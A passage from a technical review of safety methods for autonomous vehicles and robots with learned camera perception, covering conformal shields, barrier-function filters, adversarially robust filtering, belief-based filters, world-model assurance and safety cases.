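The test was a taxiing task like TaxiNet's, with a small simulated wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. The researchers placed the robot at random positions, recorded 5,500 camera images of 240 by 320 pixels, and used 825 (15%) for calibration. They tried coverage levels of 95%, 99% and 99.5%, and risk limits of 30%, 20% and 10%. A model checker then calculated the probabilities of failing and of getting stuck over up to 30 steps. It used the measured frequency of each prediction set in each state, so the calculation treats successive errors as independent. The researchers did not drive the robot with the shield switched on.

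Conformal shielding generally reduced the probability of leaving the taxiway compared with a shield that used only the network's single best estimate. Higher coverage reduced it further but also enlarged the sets of possible states, so more sets had no action that was allowed in every state. At 95% coverage, the robot seldom got stuck and completed its run more often than with the simpler shield. At higher levels, it was very likely to get stuck and completed fewer runs. Part of the reduction in failures at those levels came from runs that ended early, since a stopped robot cannot leave the taxiway.

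A stuck state is one in which the shield permits no action. The robot might then take another image, halt or alert an operator, but Scarbro and colleagues do not specify which in their method. An aircraft in flight would therefore need a backup controller as well as the shield.

A shield can leave the system stuck even when perception is perfect. If the shield has a limited look-ahead, it can permit a move towards a danger just beyond that range, after which every action may exceed the limit. Scarbro and colleagues construct a case in which a controller that obeys the shield is almost certain to get stuck.

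The paper reports that, in its taxiing model, the shield for perfect perception left at least one action available in every state. This is impossible at a 10% risk limit if the look-ahead covers two movements or more. An aircraft in the leftmost band that points left has to turn right, but commands take effect correctly only 90% of the time, and both wrong outcomes, going straight and turning left, end in failure. The best action therefore has a 10% risk of failure over one movement and at least 14.5% over two. One possible explanation is that the published model splits each movement into five internal steps, so the stated look-ahead of five steps may have covered only a single movement.

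### From one action to a whole run

For perfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues do prove a global bound:

Pr(failure within *n′* steps) ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)^*n′*

Any permitted action leads to a safe next state with probability at least 1 − λ. If the machine never gets stuck, that next state also has a permitted action, so each step multiplies the probability of survival by at least 1 − λ. The look-ahead *n* does not appear in this bound. A machine with a single action that fails with probability λ every time reaches the bound exactly.

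| Risk limit λ | Bound for 30 steps | Bound for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 3.0% | 63% |
| 0.000001 | 0.003% | 0.1% |

The permitted risk accumulates, as it does with a cap on the risk at each moment, and at ten decisions per second 1,000 steps take less than two minutes. The actual risk may be far lower because most states on a taxiway are far from an edge, but the bound cannot account for that.

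No such theorem yet exists for the conformal shield. If its coverage did hold at every step of a real run, the probability of failure over *n′* steps would be at most *n′*(α + λ), since each step carries the risk that the true state is missing from the predicted set (α) and the risk that the shield permits (λ). To keep the probability of failure to one in a million over 1,000 steps, α and λ would each have to be about one in two billion. Conformal prediction would then need about two billion labelled calibration images.

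### How the controller changes its own data

Coverage is also hard to preserve in a closed loop. Suppose that 90% of the calibration images come from the centre of the taxiway and 10% from an edge, and that the prediction sets contain the true state in 99% of the centre images and 59% of the edge images. Overall coverage is 95%. If the controller then spends half its time at an edge, coverage falls to 79%, although neither the network nor the weather has changed. Low coverage at the edge can also keep the aircraft there longer, because a set that omits the true position may permit an action that keeps the aircraft at the edge.

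Exchangeability fails here because the controller's actions determine which states produce the next images. Adding the shield changes those actions, so even calibration data from the same aircraft without the shield may be unrepresentative. To address this, Scarbro and colleagues propose calibrating on data from random actions, running the shielded system in simulation to collect new data, recalibrating, and repeating, but they leave the study of this procedure to future work. Each recalibration changes the sets, which changes the shield and the states that the aircraft visits, so the process might not converge.

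Another option is to calibrate separately in each state, as with occupied crossings. Coverage then no longer depends on how often the aircraft visits each state. For 99.5% coverage in all 15 states, this would take at least 199 images per state, or 2,985 in total, compared with 825 in the experiment. Images within a state could still differ from those used for calibration, for example if the controller reaches the edge mostly when low sun dazzles the camera.

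Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, points to recent versions of conformal prediction that explicitly account for shifts caused by interaction. Another approach, which Geng and colleagues used for their regional error limits, treats a whole run as one calibration example, so that each example includes the feedback between controller and camera.

### Barrier functions for continuous control

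A vehicle can steer at any angle within a range, so a shield cannot check its actions one by one. A control barrier function solves this with a single inequality. The designer chooses a function *h*(*x*) that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. A command is acceptable if

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*(*x*)

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, *h* may fall quickly. Close to it, *h* may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all, so the machine never crosses.

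For a robot whose speed responds instantly to commands, *h* can be the distance to a wall, and the rule limits the robot's speed towards the wall to γ*h*. With γ at 0.5 per second, the limit is 4 metres per second at a distance of 8 metres and 1 metre per second at 2 metres. If the planner requests 3 metres per second at 2 metres, the filter reduces the command to 1 metre per second. For a heavier vehicle, *h* must also account for braking distance. With several controls, the filter chooses the acceptable command closest to the planner's. This is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second.

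A perception error makes *h* wrong, so a measurement-robust barrier function tightens the rule enough to cover every state consistent with the estimate. If the estimated distance may be wrong by up to 1 metre, a system that estimates 2 metres may move at only 0.5 metres per second, because that is the limit for a true distance of 1 metre.

Large estimation errors can leave the filter without an acceptable command. For example, a robot in the middle of a corridor 10 metres wide, whose position estimate may be wrong by 6 metres in either direction, would have to move away from both walls at once. Rober, Rose and How (2026) explain in *GUARDIAN* that measurement-robust functions do not exist when the error exceeds a threshold. A related method, the robust barrier function, assumes the largest error everywhere. It exists whenever an ordinary barrier function does, but when errors are large it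 only keeps the machine inside an enlarged region around the safe one.

### GUARDIAN: images under attack

Rober and colleagues built their own filter for cameras whose images an attacker alters. The attacker may change every pixel by up to a known amount ε, in whatever pattern misleads the network most. At each time step, GUARDIAN does the following:

1. Use a neural-network verification tool to bound the estimates the network could give for any image within ε of the one received.
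2. Widen this range by the network's largest error on unaltered images. The result is a box that contains the true state.
3. Check whether the planner's command keeps the machine safe from every state in the box, whatever the wind and other disturbances do.
4. If so, pass the command on. If not, use the command with the best worst-case outcome.

The third step uses a function *V*(*x*) calculated in advance by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. This method treats control as a game in which disturbances push the machine towards danger and the controller resists. If *V*(*x*) is zero or more, the controller can keep the machine safe against every disturbance in the model.

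Rober and colleagues prove that a machine that starts in the safe set never leaves it. The proof requires the two error limits and also that, near the boundary, a single direction of control improves safety for every state in the box. As with the sets of possible states that Miao and colleagues use, a box that contained both edges of a runway would violate this condition. The system has to check at run time that the box is small enough.

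In the main test, a simulated aircraft taxied at 5 metres per second on a runway that extended 10 metres to either side of the centreline. The attack changed each pixel by at most 0.021, which is about 2% if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Without the filter, the aircraft left the runway. With GUARDIAN it stayed on, although the box extended past the edge for about 3 metres of travel. The filter responded with a full right turn, which was safe from every position the aircraft could actually have reached. All 100,000 sampled trajectories consistent with the boxes also stayed on the runway. Each step took 0.032 seconds, within the control period of 0.1 seconds.

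The images came from a flight simulator and measured 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. The taxiing network that Asaadi and colleagues studied takes 216,000 numbers as input. Verification takes longer for larger networks, and the table for *V* grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with three barrier-function methods on a one-dimensional problem. At the lower noise level, the measurement-robust and robust methods were safe but more restrictive than GUARDIAN, and the adaptive method crossed the safety boundary. At twice the noise, the measurement-robust method sometimes found no acceptable command, while GUARDIAN remained safe. None of the three methods was designed for attacks, and a one-dimensional test by GUARDIAN's developers is limited evidence about them.

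For ordinary driving, the most important assumption is the limit on the network's error for unaltered images. Rober and colleagues say that engineers can determine this limit in a calibration stage after training. The limit is a perception contract, and as with other such contracts, no set of test images can establish that it holds in every kind of weather. Fog may also change an image by much more than ε. GUARDIAN therefore protects an otherwise reliable network against small, deliberate changes to its input images, which is a narrower problem than making an unreliable network safe.

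### Filtering a belief

Unlike a box of possible states, a belief includes how probable each state is. Ahmadi and colleagues used barrier functions of the belief to verify POMDP policies. Vahs and colleagues later used them to correct a robot's commands during operation.

The robot has to reach a goal and avoid a forbidden area while uncertain of its own position. Its belief is a set of particles, each a guess at where it is. The design has three layers. A reference controller steers the average of the particles towards the goal, an information-gathering controller changes this command when the robot needs to reduce its uncertainty, and a safety filter corrects the result. The layers can run at different rates because new information arrives only with measurements, while the robot can enter the forbidden area between measurements.

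The filter records how close each particle has come to the forbidden area since the last measurement. It ranks the particles, uses the conformal rule to set aside the least safe ones, and finds the smallest change to the command that satisfies the barrier condition for all the others. With 8,000 particles and a permitted risk of 1%, it sets aside 79 particles and enforces the condition for the remaining 7,921.

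If an acceptable command always exists, the robot stays safe until the next measurement with probability at least 1 − δ. Over *M* measurements, this lower bound becomes (1 − δ)^*M*, provided that a new measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. Vahs and colleagues never observed this, but they have not ruled it out. It could easily happen to a car if its detector suddenly detected a pedestrian it had missed.

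To keep the total risk over *M* measurements at δ_total, the risk per interval has to be

δ = 1 − (1 − δ_total)^(1/*M*)

(The paper prints 1 − δ_total^(1/*M*), apparently by mistake. For a total risk of 1% over 50 measurements, the correct value is 0.02% per interval, while the printed formula gives 8.8%.)

### What the layers contribute

One simulated robot could measure only its distance from an antenna, with an accuracy that varied from place to place. Vahs and colleagues ran 100 simulations with each combination of layers.

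| Layers | Reached the goal | Stayed safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference controller only | 53% | 37% | 33% |
| With the safety filter | 5% | 98% | 5% |
| With information gathering | 97% | 41% | 40% |
| With both | 95% | 98% | 95% |

The filter alone made the robot safe but nearly useless, because every route to the goal took part of its wide belief through the forbidden area. Once the robot had narrowed its belief, the filter let it through. There were only 100 runs, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of unsafe runs with all layers is wide, at about 0.2% to 7%.

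Two existing POMDP solvers, which search a tree of possible actions and observations, never reached the goal in this test. In an easier test, the better solver succeeded in 56% of runs and the layered design in 99%. The solvers limited an average penalty based on distance from the forbidden area, so they were solving a somewhat different problem.

The information-gathering controller is trained with reinforcement learning and is guaranteed to eventually locate the robot only if that training is perfect. The safety guarantee does not depend on this controller, because the filter checks every command. The two layers can conflict. In one simulation, the robot stopped because the reference controller's direction would have taken a large part of the belief through the forbidden area. The researchers added a rule that switches to the most informative direction after a second without progress. This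 freed the robot, but they do not claim it always will.

In a third simulation, a robot could find its position only by bumping into walls. The permitted risk was 10% per interval, because the robot would not have moved at all with a lower limit. Over 50 measurements, this guarantees only a 0.5% probability of staying safe. The robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of runs, depending on the settings, so the guarantee is correct but far too loose to be a useful estimate of this robot's real risk.

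Vahs and colleagues then tested the design on a platform that floats on air bearings to imitate weightlessness. The platform detected bumps with an inertial sensor and took its velocity from a motion-capture system with added noise. The filter ran 50 times a second with 8,000 particles and guided the platform through a narrow corridor to its goal. These tests were demonstrations without failure rates. They involved no camera perception because the scenario was a spacecraft robot whose cameras had failed.

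The method requires the probability of each measurement in each state. This is simple for the simulated bump sensor, whose reading is wrong 1% of the time. The observation model for a pedestrian detector would be very difficult to measure, and it would have to include any tendency to repeat the same error.

### Beliefs about other people

A robot can also be uncertain about what a person nearby will do. A filter that guards against every possible movement is very restrictive, but one that relies on a single prediction is unsafe when the prediction is wrong. Hu studies a filter that maintains a belief over types of people, such as pedestrians and Segway riders, and their possible destinations. It guards against the worst action of any type whose probability is above a threshold. As the robot observes the person, the filter can rule out types and restrict the planner less.

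In 1,000 simulated encounters between a car and a person crossing a road, this filter kept the car safe in 94.3% of them and let it finish in time in 99.8%. A filter that did not use a belief kept the car safe in 77.7% and let it finish in time in 37.6%. The simulated person followed a policy trained to cause collisions, which included deceptive movements that kept the car's belief close to uniform for as long as possible.

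The filter and its fallback policy are both neural networks, so their safety also needs evidence. Hu simulated 20,000 encounters from random starting points that the filter rated as safe, and 438 ended in a safety failure. Hu then used a statistical bound to certify, with 99.999% confidence, a safety probability of at least 97.34%. Of the 438 failures, 338 followed a wrong inference about the person, which occurred in 475 encounters. The other 100 failures were spread across the remaining 19,525 encounters.

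Hu therefore trained a classifier to predict from the starting situation whether inference would work. Of 20,000 new encounters that the classifier accepted, 107 ended in a safety failure, and the certified probability of safety rose to 99.21%. The classifier rejected 4.67% of starting situations, in which the car would hand control to a person or a more cautious filter. If that fallback failed every time, the overall probability of safety would be about 94.6%, so the improvement depends on how good the fallback is.

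Each simulated encounter runs with the filter active, so the calibration accounts for the filter's effect on events. The guarantee still applies only to the simulated person's behaviour, and real people may react differently to the car. Hu assumes that the car's actions don't change the distribution of encounters and acknowledges that this assumption may fail. A person less aggressive than the adversarial policy would probably cause fewer accidents, but the guarantee doesn't cover that case. In the experiments, the car observed the person's movements directly rather than through a camera.

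### What each method needs from perception

| Method | Assumption about perception | Strongest result | Camera test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal shield | Calibration images match those that the shielded machine will record | Local guarantee, stated as a goal | Simulated images; closed loop calculated from error rates |
| GUARDIAN | The network's error never exceeds a fixed limit, and neither does the attack | Machine never leaves the safe set | Simulated images of 128 pixels |
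| Layered belief filter | Correct probability of each measurement in each state | (1 − δ)^*M* over *M* measurements | None |
| Filter for interaction | Real encounters resemble the simulated ones | 99.21% for accepted starting situations | None |

GUARDIAN's guarantee sounds the strongest, but it also rests on the assumption that is hardest to establish outdoors. None of the four has yet been tested with a real camera in a closed loop, so the evidence that they work applies mainly to the mathematics of filtering.

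They also share a dependence on the perception output, which a monitor with its own sensor avoids. A shield normally receives the same output as the planner. Suppose the detector at the pedestrian crossing cannot detect 5% of pedestrians, and the belief that the crossing is occupied has fallen to 0.000012 after three frames without a detection. A planner with a threshold of 0.001 drives on, and a shield with the same limit permits it. A shield limit a hundred times lower, at 0.00001, would block the action only until the next frame without a detection. For a pedestrian the detector cannot detect, a second check on the same belief adds almost no protection, however strict it is.

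## Making the world model the object of assurance

A planner, a shield and a safety filter fail together if they all receive the same false picture of the surroundings. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) therefore proposes concentrating the assurance effort on that picture, the world model. For a self-driving car, the world model is something like an annotated map showing the nearby lanes, signs and signals, and the position, speed, type and probable intention of every road user.

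They argue that choosing an action well may require machine learning, but a conventional program can check a proposed action by simulating it in the world model and rejecting it if a collision could follow. Engineers can assure such a program by established methods. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) defines one set of rules for the program, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which the company Mobileye promotes. Under these rules, a car must not cause an accident, whatever other vehicles do.

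But the check is reliable only if the model is accurate. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second brakes at 6 metres per second squared and so needs about 19 metres to stop. If the model places the nearest obstacle 30 metres ahead, the program lets the car drive for another half-second, which leaves 22.5 metres. If the obstacle is really 20 metres ahead, only 12.5 metres are left and the car hits it, even though the program contains no error.

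### Safe in the model, safe in the world

Jha and colleagues do not ask for a perfectly accurate model. They call a model *M* of the world *W* safely approximate if, for every action *a*,

*a* is safe in *M* ⟹ *a* is safe in *W*

The reverse is not necessarily true. A model that represents a pedestrian as one metre too wide on every side rules out some harmless paths but doesn't make any harmful path look safe. A model that shifts the pedestrian one metre to the left is not safely approximate, because it makes a harmful path on the right look safe. As with perception contracts, the size of an error matters less than which actions it makes look safe.

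The definition does not require the model to be useful. A model with an obstacle in every position satisfies it, because no action is safe in that model. Engineers therefore also need to limit how often the model blocks actions that are actually harmless.

The model must also describe the world in ordinary terms. Safety rules refer to pedestrians and lanes, so a program cannot check them against the abstract internal variables of a neural network. This constrains end-to-end designs, which have no such model to check.

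### One model or two

The checking program needs a model of the world, which an independent monitor builds from its own sensors. Jha and colleagues support such monitors for last-second braking and for checking that the car is inside its operating domain, but they see a drawback in monitors that don't use the main system's plan. If the car swings wide to give a cyclist room, a separate lane-keeping function could steer it back towards the cyclist.

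An integrated monitor checks the plan several steps ahead, so it needs a model nearly as detailed as the main system's. A cruder model would raise false alarms, so the monitor needs learned perception too. A second learned system would probably be worse than the first, because developers would spend less on it. Jha and colleagues therefore prefer a monitor that uses the main system's model, or a second model built with much the same sensors and software.

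*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues, by contrast, for building two subsystems instead of merging all sensors into one channel. For example, one subsystem could drive safely with cameras alone and the other with radar and lidar alone, so mud on a camera lens would disable only one of them.

Independent failures would also make testing far easier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that without further assumptions, developers would have to check a system on more than a billion hours of driving, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. For two independent subsystems to fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours, each may fail once in about 32,000 hours. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 95,000 hours without a failure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also allow for imperfect independence with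 a factor *c*:

Pr(both fail) ≤ *c* × Pr(first fails) × Pr(second fails)

With *c* at 100, each subsystem has to be ten times as reliable, and the test grows to about 950,000 hours. That is still about a thousandth of the original billion, but someone has to show that *c* is no more than 100. The direct way is to count joint failures, which again takes a billion hours of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, likewise conclude that there is no feasible way to validate independence.

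A monitor that shares the world model will also miss any pedestrian missing from it, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. If the monitor has its own model, something has to decide which model is right when the two disagree, and the monitor's may be the flawed one. Bloomfield and Rushby would rather combine different perception systems into a single model, provided the method of combining them is sound.

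### Predicting what the sensors should report

The method they have in mind is predictive processing, whose name comes from a theory of how the brain perceives. Ordinary perception reasons backwards from an image to its causes, which is difficult because many different scenes can produce the same image. Predictive processing starts from the model and works forwards:

1. Project the model to the next moment.
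2. Work out what each sensor should report if the model is right.
3. Compare this with what the sensor does report. The difference is the prediction error.
4. If the error is small, adjust the model slightly towards the reading.
5. If the error is large, treat it as a "surprise" and pass it to a slower reasoning process.

The reasoning process can respond by adjusting the sensors (for instance, ignoring one for a while), the model, or the vehicle's situation (for instance, moving into the shade of a truck when low sun dazzles the cameras). Jha and colleagues expect predictions to work best at the level of detected objects rather than pixels.

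Predictions also help to choose between hypotheses about what an object is. A bicycle usually moves with the traffic and a pedestrian across it, so the two hypotheses predict different positions in the next frame, and the better one accumulates smaller errors. Uber's car in Tempe could not make this comparison because it discarded the victim's earlier positions whenever her label changed.

Steps 1 to 4 are essentially a belief update. In the Kalman filter, the prediction error is *z* − μ, and the gain *K* sets the size of the correction. The standard update has no response to readings that no hypothesis explains, so step 5 adds one. A natural measure of surprise is the total probability of the reading, which the software has already calculated as the denominator in Bayes' rule. At the pedestrian crossing with a 1% prior, this probability is 0.94 for a silent frame and 0.06 for a detection.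 A reading with a probability of one in a million would suggest a cause that the model does not contain.

### What a prediction error can reveal

Suppose the model contains a clear crossing, and a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. Camera, lidar and radar all detect something the model did not predict. Jha and colleagues interpret large errors from many sensors as a change in the world, so the system adds the pedestrian to the model. The reasoning process can also infer from the van's position that part of the pavement is hidden and add a "ghost", a low-probability object, so that the car slows down before anyone appears.

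The rules work less well if only the camera detects the pedestrian at first. A large error from one sensor looks like a fault, and the proposed response is to ignore that sensor for a few frames. At 15 metres per second and ten frames per second, the vehicle travels 4.5 metres during three ignored frames. The definition of a safely approximate model suggests a better rule. The system should add unconfirmed objects at once, because this takes options away from the planner, but wait for confirmation before deleting an object, because this gives the planner new options. The drawback is that the vehicle would brake more for objects that do not exist.

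Jha and colleagues argue that the reasoning process only ever makes the model more conservative, so its mistakes cannot make the model less safe. This is true for ghosts but not for another of their examples, in which a camera detects a bicycle on a freeway, but the bicycle is a picture painted on the back of a van. The reasoning process infers from traffic law that the object must be the van. If a cyclist had strayed onto the freeway, the same inference would remove the cyclist from the model.

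The design works best when only one sensor fails. If low sun dazzles the camera and the car ahead vanishes from its output, lidar and radar still detect the car. Because only the camera's output differs greatly from the model, the system ignores the camera for a while and keeps the car in the model. But the diagnosis depends on how many sensors disagree with the model. In the deer simulation by Antonante and colleagues, the camera and lidar detectors both missed the animal. If a world model had contained the deer, both detectors would have contradicted it, and the system could have mistaken their shared failure for a change in the world and deleted the deer.

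An object that was never in the model may cause no prediction error. Jha and colleagues imagine a perception system that is blind to red cars. The model contains no red cars, so it predicts none, and the sensors report none. A small prediction error is evidence that the model agrees with the perception output, but both may be wrong about the world. Sometimes the system can infer a missing object because it hides others. If cars that the system has tracked for some time suddenly disappear, an undetected truck may have blocked the view. Jha and colleagues mention a Tesla crash in Taiwan in June 2020, in which the obstacle was an overturned truck. On an empty road, there may be no tracked cars whose disappearance would reveal the truck.

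Testing during development is meant to find systematic blindness in perception, such as a failure to detect red cars. Engineers would build a simulated world, run perception on images of it and compare the resulting model with the original, over a few million simulated miles that include rain and fog. This could reveal a blindness to red cars, but it is much less likely to reveal a blindness to people pushing bicycles at night unless someone thinks to simulate them. *Model-Centered Assurance for Safe Autonomy* (Rushby, 2021) adds another safeguard, in which two deliberately different programs build models and periodically exchange them. A program that cannot detect red cars would then receive a model that includes one, and its own perception would contradict that model's prediction. The exchange works only if the two programs do not share the same blindness.

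A slow drift can escape notice for the opposite reason, because the model follows it. Suppose a loose mount makes a camera's estimate of lane position drift by 1 millimetre per frame, in an otherwise steady drive. If the gain is 0.1, the average prediction error settles at

drift per frame ÷ *K* = 1 mm ÷ 0.1 = 10 mm

After 1,000 frames, or 100 seconds, the model is 0.99 metres out. If random noise gives each frame's error a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, an alarm threshold at three standard deviations is 0.6 metres, far above the 10 millimetres that the drift adds to each error. Averaging the errors would eventually reveal this bias, but it takes about 3,600 frames for 10 millimetres to reach three standard errors, and by then the model has drifted 3.6 metres.

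A second sensor that doesn't drift makes the camera's drift much easier to detect. If the model weights both sensors equally, its estimate settles halfway between their readings, and its difference from each grows as the camera drifts. On average, these differences reach the threshold when the camera is off by 1.2 metres and the model by 0.6 metres. Directly comparing the two sensors' readings, averaged over a few seconds, would reveal the drift even earlier.

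### Do different sensors fail independently?

The argument therefore depends heavily on sensor diversity. In 2020 Jha and colleagues called it plausible that sensors relying on different physical phenomena fail independently. In the slides for a later talk, *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (2022), Jha, Rushby and Shankar explicitly assume this, and also that faults in interpreting sensor data are rare and localized.

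The physics supports this for some conditions but not others, according to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues and a fault classification in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

| Condition | Effect | Do the sensors fail together? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sunlight | Blinds the camera, while radar still measures distance | No |
| Irrelevant metal objects | Mislead radar but probably not the camera | No |
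| Fog, heavy rain or snow | Camera may miss objects, and lidar may report reflections from particles as objects | Yes, but with different errors |
| Calibration fault | Shifts positions, while each sensor still appears healthy | Possibly |

Although the camera and lidar make different errors in fog, a false object in the lidar output does not make up for a pedestrian the camera missed. If engineers remove the false objects by making the lidar software less sensitive, it may miss pedestrians too. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* also describes the risk of combined faults, such as bad weather acting on a worn sensor, which can look like ordinary clutter and escape detectors designed for single faults.

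Networks that use different sensors may also have similar weaknesses. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) examines networks that view three-dimensional digits from different directions, and concludes that independence cannot be assumed even when the networks receive different data. Its findings do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar.

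Merging can also remove the protection that a second sensor should give when the first fails. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) tested networks that combine camera and lidar data. When lidar data were missing, a standard score for detection accuracy fell by 89% for one network and 95% for another, even though the cameras still worked. The networks had apparently learned to rely on lidar during training.

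The assumption that faults are brief holds only for some causes. *The missing link* (2021) compares two reasons a system might get an oncoming car's position wrong. Errors from rain or snow can be independent from one frame to the next, so ignoring a few bad frames is reasonable, but errors from the way the car's surface reflects last as long as the car is in view.

### Monitors that check the context

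The 2020 paper contains no mathematics or case study. *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models* (Roy, Cobb and colleagues, including Jha, 2022) describes a two-layer monitor built on the same principles. The first layer is an out-of-distribution detector that also takes into account which features contributed most to the network's decision. It raises an alarm if either of two distances exceeds its 95th percentile on the training data. Between 5% and 10% of the training images would therefore trigger an alarm. At ten frames per second, that rate would mean an alarm every second or two.

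The second layer checks whether an object fits its surroundings. It labels each object twice, once from appearance and once with help from the labels, sizes and positions of nearby objects. *Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (2022) sets out the principle that the two labels should match for an ordinary object and differ for one that is out of place, such as an elephant in a living room.

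Roy and colleagues tested this layer on a set with 106,060 images of objects in unusual settings. The probability that an out-of-place object received a higher surprise score than an ordinary one was 0.98. Using the network's confidence alone, it was 0.043, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reversing that ranking would give about 0.957, so the second layer's real advantage may be much smaller than it looks.

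They tested the two layers separately, on still images. The context came from other objects in the same image rather than from a model carried forward in time, so they did not test how predictive processing handles a sudden pedestrian or a slow drift. *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022), which applies a related two-level design to image classification, argues that ambiguous and novel inputs should trigger slower reasoning, as surprising ones do.

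### A backup behind the model

By 2024, Rushby was placing less weight on the world model. Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight architectures. If the action checker shares an unassured world model with the rest of the system, they rate the system as impossible to assure, however well engineers verify the checker. Feeding the model from several different perception systems raises the rating only to weakly assured. The fully assured designs all include a conventional emergency backup that does not use the learned model.

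They borrow the arrangement from nuclear power stations, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and a separate system can shut it down. In their driving example, the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency backup would detect an unclassified obstruction and brake hard. A safety system between the two, which also uses machine learning, could change lanes earlier. This middle system has to make emergency braking rare enough to be tolerable, but it does not have to guarantee safety.

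The guarantee then depends on what the backup covers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. They propose several backups, each assured for a narrow set of conditions such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour, and a selector that activates the right one. The selector will probably need machine learning itself, though for a simpler task. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes predictive processing as a possible route to assured perception in the longer term.

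### Correcting perception at run time

Two methods intervene between perception and control. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2026) applies surprise to agents that learn a world model by trial and error. Its method, WISER, classifies each input as clean, slightly noisy or too noisy. It cleans up slightly noisy inputs, and when inputs are too noisy, the agent can rely on its own predictions until the observations recover. In simulated driving and other tasks, WISER preserved performance under several kinds of noise better than the comparison methods. It addresses sensor faults, but an agent relying on its predictions could still miss a pedestrian who appears in the meantime.

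Miao and colleagues' perception-contract method generates possible true states with a Bayesian neural network, without using predictions from earlier frames. Every weight in the network is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number, so each run on the same estimate draws new weights and gives another possible state. The software discards states from which the controller cannot guarantee safety. It then ranks the rest by how close the car is to leaving its lane, hitting the car ahead or turning across the lane, and passes the riskiest to the controller.

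In principle, this can correct a persistent bias that predictive processing would absorb, because the network learned from true positions. But it can correct only errors like those in its training data, which Miao and colleagues collected in three hours of simulated driving with a safe controller, in 20 kinds of weather. A safe controller seldom takes a car to the edge of its lane, so the data probably included few examples from the most dangerous states.

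Without the correction, all 45 drives in bad weather were unsafe and all nine in clear weather were safe. With the correction, every drive in the mildest of the five bad conditions was safe. The severity of the weather does not explain the 12 remaining failures, since only one occurred in the second-worst condition and four occurred in the third-worst. Seven of the 12 occurred on the left-hand bend.

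The safety proof requires the learned set to contain the true state at every step, but the set missed it in 8.8% of the test data. If the misses were independent, a drive would have about a 1% chance of completing 50 steps without one. Yet the correction made 33 drives safe, so either the misses clustered in a few drives or most of them did no harm. The proof can explain a drive's safety only if the drive had no misses, and Miao and colleagues do not report whether this was true of the 33.

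## The safety case and the evidence it can carry

Proofs, test results, monitors and filters each support only part of the claim that a machine is safe. An assurance case, also called a safety case, combines them in one argument. Its top claim rests on subclaims, which rest on further subclaims or on evidence such as measurements and proofs. Regulators already use such arguments for conventional systems. The US Food and Drug Administration uses them for insulin pumps, and the FAA accepts them for aviation systems, according to *Assurance Case Patterns for Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Neural Networks* (Kaur, Ivanov and colleagues, 2020).

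### A case for the taxiing aircraft

A top claim needs a hazard, a rate and a set of conditions. For the camera-guided aircraft, it might be that in daylight, on dry runways with intact markings, the aircraft leaves the pavement at most once in ten million hours of taxiing. The subclaims might look like this:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption that joins it to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: the network's error stays within its perception contract | Tests on labelled images from every position and kind of weather | Images in service resemble the test images |
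| Belief update: the belief gives the true position enough probability | Complete recorded runs, including errors that last | The observation model allows for repeated errors |
| Planner: its actions keep the aircraft on the pavement | Proof or model checking | Perception meets the contract, and the aircraft moves as modelled |
| Monitor: it detects dangerous errors and departures from the operating domain | Tests with deliberate faults | Whatever misleads the network does not also mislead the monitor |
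| Backup: it stops the aircraft on the pavement | Braking tests and proof | The alarm comes early enough |

Engineers can support the subclaims about the planner and the backup with established methods. They have only samples to support the subclaims about perception and the belief, and usually only samples for the monitor as well.

The top claim can be false even if every subclaim is true, because the subclaims together may not imply it. Suppose the aircraft is taxiing at 5 metres per second when it strays 2 metres from the centreline, and it will leave the pavement if it travels another 10 metres. Engineers have shown that the monitor raises an alarm within one second of that point and that the backup then stops the aircraft within 6.25 metres. Both subclaims are true, but the aircraft can travel 5 metres before the alarm and 6.25 metres after it, which takes it off the pavement. The monitor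 would have to raise the alarm within 0.75 seconds to prevent this.

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems, identified 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. It found comparatively few requirements on the interfaces of sensing, perception and neural components, even in the fields where those requirements matter most.

Doubts also add up. If engineers are 99% sure of each of the five subclaims and each of the five assumptions in the table, the probability that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%. A wrong assumption does not necessarily cause an accident, but it means the argument no longer supports the rate in the top claim.

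### Arguing about the network or about the whole loop

Kaur and colleagues divide the argument into two claims. One is that a mathematical model of the machine, connected to the actual neural network, is safe. The other is that the model matches the real machine. They offer two patterns for showing that the model is safe.

The modular pattern uses assume-guarantee reasoning, as perception contracts do, so it depends on a stated property of the network. The holistic pattern does not need one, because its evidence comes from analysing the complete loop.

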